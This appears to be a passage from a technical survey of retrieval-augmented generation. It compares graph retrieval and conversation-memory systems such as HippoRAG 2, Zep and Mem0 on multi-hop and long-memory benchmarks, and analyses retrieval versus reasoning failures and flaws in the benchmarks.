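HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG, NexusRAG and GFM-RAG all return a short ranked list of passages without checking that it contains a complete path from the question to the answer. If that path spans five passages, a single irrelevant passage in a top-five list leaves it incomplete.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NGDBench*, tested questions that require such chains. One question uses a graph of 351,263 links that a language model extracted from records of AI agents using software tools. It asks for every entity reachable from a "complete report" step in one to five "followed by" links. The four correct entities are additional metrics, system uptime, network configuration and system specifications.

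Li and colleagues tried a search that returns the 15 triples most similar to the question. It retrieved the triple linking additional metrics to the complete report, along with other triples about reports, but not the whole chain. The reader model found no links leading out of the complete report and returned only that entity.

The question's wording partly explains the error. In the retrieved triple, "additional metrics" comes before "the complete report", so the correct answer requires following that link backwards, which "reachable from" doesn't make clear. But a reader that ignored direction would still have lacked the rest of the chain, and a list of triples doesn't show that some are missing.

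HippoRAG 2 failed on a shorter chain. The question asked for the entities exactly two "uses server" links from a mineral information server, and the search returned unrelated conversations about server errors. Across all the questions about this graph that ask for entities rather than totals, its F1 was 0.022, compared with 0.194 for the search over triples. The test puts HippoRAG 2 at a disadvantage because it searched the original documents, while the questions use identifiers from the extracted graph. Li and colleagues did not test LinearRAG, NexusRAG or GFM-RAG.

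A database can follow every link if a language model translates the question into a formal query. On three graphs built from structured data, the best model at writing such queries scored an F1 of 0.46 to 0.57, while the search over triples never exceeded 0.004. But even a correct query can't find links that are missing from the graph. Li and colleagues had deliberately removed some links to imitate faulty records, and for a question about a person's accounts, GPT-5.1-Codex wrote a correct query that returned only one of the three accounts.

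## Graph memory of conversations in Zep and Mem0

The systems described so far index documents that rarely change. An assistant's memory of its conversations grows with every message, and some new facts replace old ones. If a user lives in San Francisco in January and moves to Boston in March, the assistant needs the newer fact to answer "Where do I live?" and the older one to answer "Where did I live in February?" Zep and Mem0 are commercial memory services built for this. Zep keeps old facts and dates them, while the standard version of Mem0 deletes facts that a newer one contradicts.

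### How Zep dates its facts

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph with three layers. The bottom layer holds the original messages, the middle one holds entities joined by facts, and the top one holds summaries of clusters of entities, much like the community reports in Microsoft GraphRAG.

When a message arrives in Zep, a language model reads it with the previous four and lists the entities. Zep searches the graph for similar names, and the model decides whether each entity is new. The model then writes the facts that link the entities. Zep stores each fact as an edge with a short label, such as WORKS_FOR, and a full sentence.

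Every edge carries four times. Two record when the fact began and stopped being true, and the other two record when Zep stored it and when Zep marked it as out of date. Suppose a user writes "I live in San Francisco" on 10 January and "I moved to Boston two weeks ago" on 20 March. Zep should end up with these two edges:

| Fact | True from | True until | Stored | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
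| Lives in San Francisco | 10 January | 6 March | 10 January | 20 March |
| Lives in Boston | 6 March | – | 20 March | – |

To catch such changes, the language model compares each new fact with similar facts in the graph. If two conflict and their time periods overlap, Zep marks the old one as ending on the date the new one began. Newer messages always take priority, so a joke or a slip could make Zep mark a correct fact as ended.

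Zep searches by embedding, by shared words (BM25) and by following links from what it has found. The reader model receives the best facts with their date ranges, so it can answer both questions about the user's home. However, *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) points out that Zep ignores time when it searches. So an expired fact can take the place of a current one in the results.

### How Mem0 adds and deletes facts

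The standard version of Mem0 has no graph. It stores short sentences, each with an embedding. A language model reads each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and writes down the facts worth keeping (Chhikara, Khant et al., *Mem0*, 2025). For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, merge it into an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

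Deletion keeps the memory small but loses history. After the move to Boston, Mem0 might not be able to retrieve where the user lived in February. In the paper's pseudocode, the delete step also removes the old memory without storing the new fact, which would leave no record of where the user lives now. This may only be an error in the write-up.

A second version adds a graph of entities and triples to these sentences. As in Zep, when a new triple conflicts with an old one, a language model marks the old one as invalid but keeps it. To answer a question, the system collects the relations around the entities in the question and matches the whole question against all the triples. The reader gets these triples along with the ordinary memories, so comparing the two versions shows what the graph adds.

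### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people about their daily lives. Most comparisons use ten conversations of about 600 turns each. According to *AMA* (2026), these come with 841 single-hop questions, 282 multi-hop questions, 321 questions about time and 96 open-domain questions that also require outside knowledge. A multi-hop question in LoCoMo needs facts from several sessions of a conversation but not necessarily a bridge entity, so it can be easier than a chained question in MuSiQue.

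Chhikara and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, because F1 would give a high score to "Alice is born in July" when the month in the reference answer is March. But they prompted the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The user reveals facts in passing, for example by asking for help insuring a new car. Multi-session questions require combining or comparing facts from two or more sessions, and knowledge-update questions concern facts that have changed. The usual version has about 115,000 tokens of chat per question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million.

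LongMemEval uses GPT-4o as its judge, with a separate prompt for some question types. The judge agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. When a fact has changed, it accepts an answer that also mentions the old value, as long as the updated value is right.

Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory feature on just 97 questions, with much shorter histories. With GPT-4o, it answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when the model read the whole history. ChatGPT usually recorded the facts at first but often altered them later when it compressed its notes. Mem0 runs the same risk when it merges and deletes memories.

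### Mem0's own comparison

The Mem0 paper seems to mislabel its scores by question type. Its overall scores match the scores by type only if the "single-hop" column covers 282 questions, "multi-hop" 96 and "open-domain" 841. With those counts, they match to within 0.01 points for all six memory systems in the paper. The table below therefore uses the types that the counts imply, with the paper's labels in brackets. Scores are the percentage of answers that the judge accepted.

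| Question type | Questions | Mem0 | Mem0 with graph | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop ("single-hop") | 282 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| About time | 321 | 55.5 | 58.1 | 49.3 |
| Single-hop ("open-domain") | 841 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Open-domain ("multi-hop") | 96 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| All | 1,540 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 66.0 |

The graph did not help on multi-hop questions under either reading of the labels. With the corrected labels, it lowered the score by 1.4 points, or about four questions. It raised the score on questions about time by 2.6 points, or about eight questions. This gain may not come from the graph's structure, because the graph version gave the reader model about twice as much text (3,616 tokens against 1,764).

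Giving the model the whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens, scored 72.9%, higher than every memory system in the paper. It was also slower, with a median of 9.9 seconds per answer compared with 0.7 for Mem0 and 1.1 for its graph version.

Plain RAG scored at most 61.0%, but the comparison was unfair to it. Chhikara and colleagues retrieved no more than two chunks because they reasoned that more would cover the whole conversation, which is true only of the largest chunks. The best RAG setting used chunks of 256 tokens, so its reader received less than a third as much text as Mem0's.

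### Zep's results on LongMemEval

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on the 115,000-token version of LongMemEval and compared it with giving the model the whole history. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-4o as the reader:

| Question type | Whole history | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-session | 44.3 | 57.9 |
| About time | 45.1 | 62.4 |
| Changed facts | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| User's preferences | 20.0 | 56.7 |
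| Detail from the user, one session | 81.4 | 92.9 |
| Detail from the assistant, one session | 94.6 | 80.4 |
| All | 60.2 | 71.2 |

With Zep, the answering model received about 1,600 tokens instead of the full history of 115,000, and it answered in 2.6 seconds instead of 28.9. Accuracy rose substantially on multi-session questions and questions about time. It rose only five points on questions about changed facts, where marking old facts as invalid should help most. On those questions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 2.5 points lower with Zep than with the whole history.

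The paper doesn't compare its system with a plain search over the messages, so the results can't show how much the graph contributed. Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-4o scored 87.0% when given only the sessions that contained the evidence and 60.6% when given all the sessions. Any method that removes most of the irrelevant text might therefore produce a similar gain.

### The dispute over LoCoMo

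Mem0 published a score of 66.0% for Zep, which Zep's staff disputed in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*. They say that Mem0's researchers registered both speakers as the same kind of user, attached dates to the message text instead of using the proper field, and ran the searches one after another. They reported 75.1% with the correct settings and noted that an earlier version of the post had miscalculated the figure. *LoCoMo*, a page by another competitor, Hebb Mind, says that Zep had earlier claimed 84%, that an audit recalculated this as 58.4%, and that Mem0 published a rebuttal of Zep's criticism.

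Both companies now report much higher scores on LoCoMo, 91.6% for Mem0 and 94.7% for Zep. Hebb Mind could not reproduce Mem0's score with Mem0's public test code. Memori Labs, which also sells a memory product, ran both systems and got much lower scores. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) also reports a much lower score for Mem0, but did not test Zep. The paper proposes its own method, SOMEM, but has no evident stake in either company.

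| Who measured | Whole conversation | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues (Mem0) | 72.9 | 66.9, or 68.4 with graph | 66.0 |
| Zep, in reply | – | – | 75.1 |
| Memori Labs | 87.5 | 62.5 | 79.1 |
| *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* | 84.2 | 80.3 | – |
| Mem0, in 2026 | – | 91.6 | – |
| Zep, in 2026 | – | – | 94.7 |

The reader models, prompts and judges differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Giving the reader model the whole conversation scored higher than both products in every row that includes that baseline.

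In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) found that 99 of the test's 1,540 reference answers are wrong. One names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation shows only a red sports car. A perfect system should therefore score about 93.6%, which is lower than Zep's latest claim. penfieldlabs also gave the judge deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and the judge accepted 62.8% of them. It usually rejected wrong names and dates but accepted vague answers. Differences of a few points on LoCoMo are therefore hard to interpret, including the graph's small effects in Mem0's paper.

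LoCoMo also has no questions about changed facts, as Zep points out in its post, so it cannot test the feature on which the two products differ most.

### Tests by other researchers

The comparison in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* gives the clearest breakdown by question type, again as the percentage of accepted answers.

| Question type | Whole conversation | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 94.2 | 83.8 |
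| Multi-hop | 80.9 | 77.0 |
| Open-domain | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| About time | 72.6 | 82.2 |

Mem0 scored lower than a model that reads the whole conversation on single-hop and multi-hop questions, but almost ten points higher on questions about time. One likely reason is that Mem0 stores facts with timestamps, whereas the other model has to work out each date itself. However, Memori Labs found that reading the whole conversation scored 26 points higher than Mem0 on questions about time, so Mem0's advantage seems to depend on the reader model and the prompt.

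*Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) reran both products on LoCoMo and also got results that depended on the reader model. With GPT-4.1, Mem0 scored far higher than Zep on all three measures. With Llama-3.1-8B, Zep scored higher on two of the three. Zep's average scores with GPT-4.1 were below 8 out of 100, which suggests a faulty set-up like the one Zep had complained about.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model given the whole history scored 66.6% on LongMemEval, compared with 59.4% for Mem0. The paper, from the University of Illinois, also proposes its own memory method. Its result goes against Zep's early 2025 finding that memory beats the whole history on this test. Newer models probably read 115,000 tokens better than GPT-4o did, and many can now take in up to a million. The longer version of LongMemEval, at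 1.5 million tokens, would still be too much for most of them.

### When a new fact contradicts an old one

The HippoRAG paper claims that the system can learn new facts just by adding edges, but Wu and colleagues note that it needs some re-indexing with every new session.

The three standard test sets have fixed text, so they don't test whether added edges can correct old ones. The tests of growing collections added more text but no corrections.

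HippoRAG has no step that retires an old edge. Suppose its graph links a user only to San Francisco and Boston. With the user as the only seed and a damping factor of 0.5, the random walk gives the user a score of 2/3 and each city 1/6, whichever fact is newer. On a question about the mayor of the user's city, the walk would continue to passages about both cities. HippoRAG 2 would probably match both triples as well, but it returns the original text, so the reader model can still choose correctly if the passages carry dates. *HEAMS* (2026), for example, indexes each conversation session as one passage for HippoRAG 2.

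*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes contradictions of this kind. One part gives the system a long numbered list of facts in which later entries overwrite earlier ones. *MoM* (2026) reports 455 facts in the shortest list and 18,332 in the longest, with 55% to 63% of the items overwritten at least once. Some questions require a single fact, while others require a chain of facts that must all be current.

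Mem0 did badly on the chains. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports that it answered 19%, 25% and 17% of questions correctly at the three list lengths, with 100 questions at each length. A system that found the right facts but guessed between one old and one new value at each of two hops would be right 25% of the time. The test compares whole systems, so it can't show whether Mem0 failed to store the new facts, delete the old ones or find either.

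A change to one fact can also make others out of date. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a project has 1,600 annotators and therefore needs 5 external ones. If the first number changes, the second has to change too, although no message contradicts it. Zep's check would probably miss this, because it looks for facts that conflict with the new one.

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 simulated conversations, to test such cases. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest existing approach they tried gave the current answer 20.5% of the time, and giving the model the whole conversation scored 14.9%. Length doesn't explain the low scores, since most of the conversations have only about 3,000 tokens. Their own system, StateMem, records which facts depend on which and flags the dependent ones when something changes, and it scored 36.3%. They designed the test around this ability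 and stated every dependency outright, so StateMem's lead may be smaller in real conversations.

Better retrieval would not remove these errors. On LongMemEval, Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the sessions that contained the evidence, and it still failed 36 of 306 questions. LLM judges from two model families agreed that the model had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts in 16 of those failures, though human annotators tended to cite this cause less often. This cause accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on multi-session questions but only 2 of the 8 on changed facts.

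## Wrong answers when the right passage was found

A system can find the right passage and still answer wrongly. The passage may not state the needed fact, or the language model may overlook the fact or combine it badly with others. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) measured this problem at each hop of the MuSiQue questions and attributed nearly half of all failures to it. The paper's figures support a much smaller share, and much of that share seems to come from flaws in MuSiQue.

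### Counting failures hop by hop

Mo and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on 2,417 MuSiQue questions. The model wrote a sub-question, received the three passages that BM25 ranked highest, and then either wrote another sub-question or answered. MuSiQue has its own sub-questions, called hops, and marks a supporting passage for each of the 6,404.

A second model, also GPT-4.1-mini, then judged whether the passages collected so far contained enough to answer each sub-question, without access to the reference answer. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 184 of 200 cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

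| Hop | Number of hops | Needed fact available (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,417 | 68.5 |
| Second | 2,417 | 43.7 |
| Third | 1,165 | 30.7 |
| Fourth | 405 | 18.5 |
| All | 6,404 | 49.1 |

Later hops depend on what the system found earlier. If it identifies the wrong person at the first hop, its next searches are about that person.

Mo and colleagues call a hop a retrieval failure if the system did not find the supporting passage, and an extraction failure if it found the passage but the judge saw no usable fact. By their main count, 30.7% of hops were retrieval failures and 27.3% were extraction failures. They infer that even a perfect retriever would leave 47% of these failures.

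### Two rates for the same failure

The paper also gives an extraction failure rate of about 9% per hop. The higher rate counts a supporting passage as found if it is among the passages accumulated over several searches. The lower rate counts it only if the search at that hop returned it:

| | Judge saw the fact | Judge did not see the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Search at this hop returned the supporting passage | 2,677 | 598 |
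| Search at this hop did not return it | 468 | 2,661 |

The 598 extraction failures here are 9.3% of all hops, and 18% of the hops where the fact was unavailable.

The lower rate is more believable. The broader count adds about 1,160 hops, but the judge found the fact in only 13 of them, compared with 82% of the hops in the table's top row. A passage contains the same facts whether this search or an earlier one retrieved it, so the judge probably never received most of the added passages. The system may have retrieved them only at a later step, which would make them late retrievals.

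### What searching again can repair

The researchers tried two ways to repair failed hops. One rephrased the sub-question and fetched three more passages. The other, reranking, fetched 20 candidates and kept the three that a slower but more accurate model scored highest. They applied each method either at every hop or only at hops that a small classifier flagged as lacking the fact. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly, with BM25 as the retriever.

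| Test set and remedy | No remedy | Every hop | Flagged hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, reranking | 51.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| MuSiQue, rephrased search | 51.9 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| HotpotQA, rephrased search | 48.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, rephrased search | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.9 |

When the supporting passage had been missing, reranking raised accuracy by 25.3 points and rephrasing raised it by 8.6. When the system already had the passage, searching again lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. This difference is expected, because another search cannot add a passage the system already has.

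Extra passages can also lower accuracy. On three-hop questions, rephrasing at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while rephrasing only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1. Mo and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant passages that mislead the model at later steps.

Replacing BM25 with Contriever, a dense retriever, increased extraction failures from 598 to 725, while MuSiQue accuracy stayed almost the same (51.2% against 51.9%). Where both retrievers found the supporting passage, 77% of BM25's extraction failures also occurred with Contriever, so most of them do not depend on the retriever.

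### Facts that the passages never state

For each extraction failure, Mo and colleagues searched the collection for passages that contained the answer. In 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases, none of these passages stated the needed fact. If so, the passage that MuSiQue marks as supporting does not support the answer, no reader could have extracted the answer from it, and most of these "extraction failures" are flaws in the test set.

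One likely source of these errors is how MuSiQue's questions were made. About 36% of the sub-questions are shorthand for knowledge-graph triples, such as "UHF, distributed by". A passage can mention a film and a company without stating that the company distributed the film. HotpotQA's crowd workers, by contrast, wrote their questions while looking at the two paragraphs, and only 3.1% of HotpotQA hops were extraction failures with BM25 and 4.5% with Contriever.

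The judge's strictness probably explains some of the other cases. In 12 of its 16 disagreements with the human annotators, the judge found no usable fact where the humans found one.

*ConRAG* reports that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) have at least one link that no document supports, compared with 95 of 6,785 (1.4%) on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The system's three reported scores were each 3 to 5 points higher on the MuSiQue questions without this fault.

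In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had two people check whether the passages supplied with each question support exactly one answer and whether the reference answer matches it. A third person settled disagreements. They kept 278 of 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 333 of 400 from HotpotQA, but only 255 of 600 from MuSiQue. Across the three sets, the most common reasons for rejection were a missing link between facts (38%) and an ambiguous question (36%).

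The 57% rejection rate for MuSiQue is probably higher than the rate for the whole dataset, because at least three quarters of the sampled questions had three or more supporting passages, while only 48% of the validation questions have three or more hops. The two checkers also disagreed on 14% of the MuSiQue questions.

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checked for faulty questions only among those that almost every model got wrong, and removed 7 of 80. One of the seven was "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?" The reference answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but all nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza, who is also a child of that father.

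These faults lower every system's score, so they matter more for estimating how much improvement is still possible than for comparing two systems. A company whose documents state facts plainly would probably see fewer extraction failures than Mo and colleagues did.

### Why studies blame different causes

Studies of MuSiQue errors disagree about how many to blame on retrieval, partly because they count different things. All the shares below are percentages.

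| System | What the researchers counted | Share blamed on retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG, one search | Wrong answers | 98.4 |
| A-RAG, repeated searches | Wrong answers | 66–69 |
| CARL, repeated searches | 100 wrong answers, sorted by cause | 48 |
| Mo and colleagues' system | Hops lacking the fact | 82, or 53 by the broader count |

The LinearRAG figure comes from *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the paper that introduced NexusRAG. With a single search, even NV-Embed-v2 ranks all the supporting passages in its top five for only 37.6% of the MuSiQue questions. A rule that attributes errors to retrieval whenever a passage is missing would do so for 62% of the questions, even if retrieval caused none of them.

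A passage may also be missing even though the retriever could have found it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but a system may settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. It never searches for the passages on Douglass and his wife, Helen Pitts Douglass, although they are in the collection.

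To estimate how often models answer wrongly after finding the right passage, Wei and colleagues took A-RAG, in which the language model chooses its own searches, and added a checklist of unanswered sub-questions. They kept the retriever and the collection the same. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers attributed to a missing passage fell from 382 to 234 with one embedding model and from 383 to 274 with another. Total errors fell only from 551 to 533 with the first and from 577 to 572 with the second.

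Part of the drop in missing passages comes from how errors are labelled. If the model checks off a sub-question on its list too early, Wei and colleagues count this as a reasoning error even if a passage is missing. Plain A-RAG has no checklist, so the same mistake counts as a missing passage. With the first embedding model, reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers, and refusals to answer rose from 7% to 13%. These increases offset about four fifths of that drop. The experiment shows that better questions can recover some missing passages, but it doesn't show that they would correct most of the wrong answers.

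*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) sorts 100 wrong MuSiQue answers by cause. The answers came from CARL, a seven-billion-parameter model that searches with BM25. The paper attributes 48 errors to irrelevant passages and 14 to badly worded searches. In 16 cases the model left a fact out of its notes on what it had read, and in 19 it had the right facts but combined them wrongly or gave the wrong final answer. About a third of the errors therefore came after retrieval had worked, though a stronger reader model would probably make fewer of them.

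### Distracting passages

The passages most likely to mislead a model contain a true fact about the wrong year, place or person. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight (downloadable) models on 959 multiple-choice questions. A typical question asks for the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015, and the misleading passage gives the wage for 2016. A comparison passage falsely gives the 2016 wage as the 2015 wage.

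The table covers only questions that the models answered correctly without any passage. It gives the percentage of these for which they then switched to the misleading answer.

| Misleading passage | Alone | With the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or person | 29.3 | 0.9 |
| False | 75.4 | 21.0 |

True but irrelevant passages therefore did little harm as long as the right passage was there too. False passages did much more harm, especially when they came first. They misled the models 38.1% of the time in that position, compared with 3.9% when the right passage came first.

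Models often fail to notice that a passage doesn't apply to the question. In a separate test on 200 questions, they recognized only 62.4% of the true but irrelevant passages as irrelevant. Telling models to use only passages that apply, and otherwise to decline to answer, roughly halved the errors from irrelevant passages. But the models also declined far more often, and their accuracy fell even when they had the right passage.

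These results probably understate the danger of misleading passages in multi-hop search, because the models already knew the answers, each question needed only one fact, and the models saw only one misleading passage at a time. A multi-hop system may also have to choose a bridge entity without the right passage, and a wrong choice then misdirects later searches. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, in which a system searches for a similar but wrong family of compounds and then keeps searching for it. Accuracy was 30.9% when this happened and 84.8% when it did not. Some of that gap may exist because harder questions cause both the wrong searches and the wrong answers.

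### Inside the reader model

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, looked for signs of such errors inside Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model. For each answer, they built an attribution graph, in which nodes represent tokens at each of the model's layers and edge weights show how strongly one token influenced another as the model produced the answer.

Influences inside a language model do not normally add up, because its components respond nonlinearly. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced some components with an approximation built from simpler units. They also froze the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. Influences do add up in this simplified model, so the researchers could sum them for each pair of tokens.

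One study compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of the three standard multi-hop sets. The graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections. In the graphs of wrong answers, more groups of three nodes had no links between them, and a single node tended to dominate by PageRank. Right answers also drew more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, where models typically combine information from different tokens.

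This comparison doesn't isolate the reader's own failures. The researchers ran an ordinary retrieval for each question, so some wrong answers may have had shallow graphs because a passage was missing. Harder questions could also produce both shallower graphs and more errors.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the reader, using 667 MuSiQue questions whose prompts deliberately mixed supporting passages with irrelevant ones. When the model answered correctly, the question's tokens influenced each other more, especially in the early layers. When it answered incorrectly, more influence went directly from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. The researchers interpret this as the model relying on text that resembles the question before it has worked out what the question means.

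They then changed the attention weights while the model was answering, without retraining it. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the model's own output by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions.

In one example, the question was which character the singer who performed "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line plays in *Country Strong*. The unmodified model answered with the singer's name, "Tim McGraw". With the changed weights, it gave the character's name, James Canter.

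The gain supports their explanation, but it is modest, and they measured it on the same 667 questions they had studied to design the change. They also tested only one model, which is far weaker than those now in use.

### Whether current models can combine two facts

Small models still make mistakes when given all the evidence. Chu and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on the 866 questions that had passed their check. The models answered 81.4% correctly. People who read the models' reasoning found at least one unsupported step in 20.7% of the responses. In 42% of these steps the model stated a fact that the passages did not support, and in 27% it misjudged what the passages established, for example by claiming that they did not contain the answer.

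Other responses contained correct reasoning steps but ended in the wrong answer. When asked whether the director of *Please Give* or of *Moonstruck* was born first, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but then answered *Please Give*.

Passage position matters for small models as well. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that accuracy falls to the level of the least visible passage needed to answer the question. Models that reason at length before answering avoided this drop and did as well with the irrelevant passages as without them.

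Stronger 2026 models seldom fail to combine facts when the prompt is short. Tao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max 790 MuSiQue questions with all their passages, and the models answered 86% to 89% correctly. On the 73 questions left after seven faulty ones were removed, they scored 93% to 97%.

However, correct answers on MuSiQue are weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. A model still got about 73% of the questions it had answered correctly right after one supporting passage was deleted from each. Either memorized facts or shortcuts could explain this.

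Tao and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions and their evidence around fictional people and things, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. The three models still scored 90% to 94.5% on the 73 rewritten questions. Six older models averaged 58.8% on the same questions, so models' ability to combine facts in a short prompt has improved a great deal.

The models did worse when the passages also contained complete but wrong chains. In the researchers' example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum, while Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at the West Museum. A model asked where the son's manuscript is displayed could follow the nephew's chain and answer the West Museum. On all 790 rewritten questions, the three models scored 68.5% to 83.5%, and about two thirds of their wrong answers were the endpoint of a wrong chain.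 With these questions, deleting a supporting passage prevented a correct answer 94% of the time, so they test whether a model follows the chain much better than the originals do.

A graph search that follows links from an entity can easily return passages about both the son and the nephew. Retrieval would count as good if the right chain were among them, but the reader model would still have to choose that chain.

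Long prompts make the task much harder. Tao and colleagues hid similar chains in documents of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions, three times each. Claude Opus 5 did best at 82.6%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.5%, and most of the others scored below 45%. The models had to both find the facts and join them, so the scores do not show which step failed. A retriever that selected the right few passages would do most of the finding for the model.

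## Plain and graph retrieval on the same questions

Most of the scores so far come from researchers presenting their own retrieval systems. Two studies instead ran plain RAG and several existing graph-based systems on the same questions. Both found that a graph can help on questions that join several facts but seldom helps on questions about one fact. Their results suggest that the gains depend heavily on how much text each system gives the reader model and how the researchers score the answers.

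### One passage size and one reader

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared plain RAG with RAPTOR, HippoRAG 2, Microsoft GraphRAG and a simpler method that looks up triples in a knowledge graph. Every system used passages of about 256 tokens and the same embedding model, and retrieved ten items per question. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. A single script generated all the answers from the saved retrieval results, so differences between the systems' own prompts could not affect the scores.

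The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MultiHop-RAG and NovelQA. MultiHop-RAG has 2,556 questions about news articles, and NovelQA has questions about novels. In MultiHop-RAG, inference questions ask for a person or thing that fits facts from several articles, and temporal questions ask about the order of events. Null questions have no answer in the collection, so the model should decline to answer. The table gives F1 for Natural Questions and HotpotQA and the percentage of correct answers for the other two. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers.

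| Questions | Plain RAG | RAPTOR | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG, local | Microsoft GraphRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64.8 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 |
| MultiHop-RAG, inference | 92.2 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG, comparison | 57.6 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG, temporal | 30.7 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
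| MultiHop-RAG, null | 96.0 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 80.1 | 19.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG, all | 67.0 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 |
| NovelQA, single-hop | 68.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| NovelQA, multi-hop | 47.3 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 47.0 | 34.4 |

Han and colleagues conclude that plain RAG is better for single facts and graph methods are better for multi-hop questions. The conclusion about single facts is well supported, but the evidence for the one about multi-hop questions comes mainly from the temporal questions, since HippoRAG 2 gained only three points on HotpotQA and half a point on NovelQA's multi-hop questions.

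The temporal gains may not come entirely from better retrieval. In the table, the higher a system scores on temporal questions, the lower it scores on null questions. A reader that declines to answer less often would produce this pattern, because it would get more temporal questions right but also answer more null questions, which it should refuse. Microsoft GraphRAG's global search is the extreme case, responding wrongly to about four in five null questions.

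The method that gave the reader only triples did worst, with an F1 of 25.0 on HotpotQA. Its graph contained only 65.8% of the answer entities. Adding the source text raised the score to 42.6, still far below plain RAG. This supports HippoRAG's choice to search a graph but give the reader the original passages.

Han and colleagues also tested summaries written to answer a question, such as one about a person's role in a meeting. On all four summary sets, global search's summaries shared fewer word pairs with the human-written references than plain RAG's did. Global search also scored lower on three of the four sets on a measure that compares meaning. GPT-5.4 then judged pairs of summaries, seeing each pair in both orders. Global search won only 3% of comparisons for comprehensiveness on one set and 8% on another, though it won slightly more than half for diversity. Edge and colleagues had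 found that global search won on comprehensiveness, but their questions were about whole collections, while Han and colleagues' questions were mostly about particular people or events.

### Equal amounts of text

With the limit of ten items, some methods gave the reader more text than others. On MultiHop-RAG, plain RAG's ten passages totaled 3,631 tokens, while Microsoft GraphRAG's ten entities, with their descriptions, relationships and community reports, totaled 9,770. The researchers therefore reran plain RAG with enough extra passages to match GraphRAG's token count, this time with Llama-3.1-70B as the reader.

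| MultiHop-RAG questions | Plain RAG | Plain RAG, same length | Microsoft GraphRAG, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Comparison | 56.3 | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| Temporal | 25.7 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
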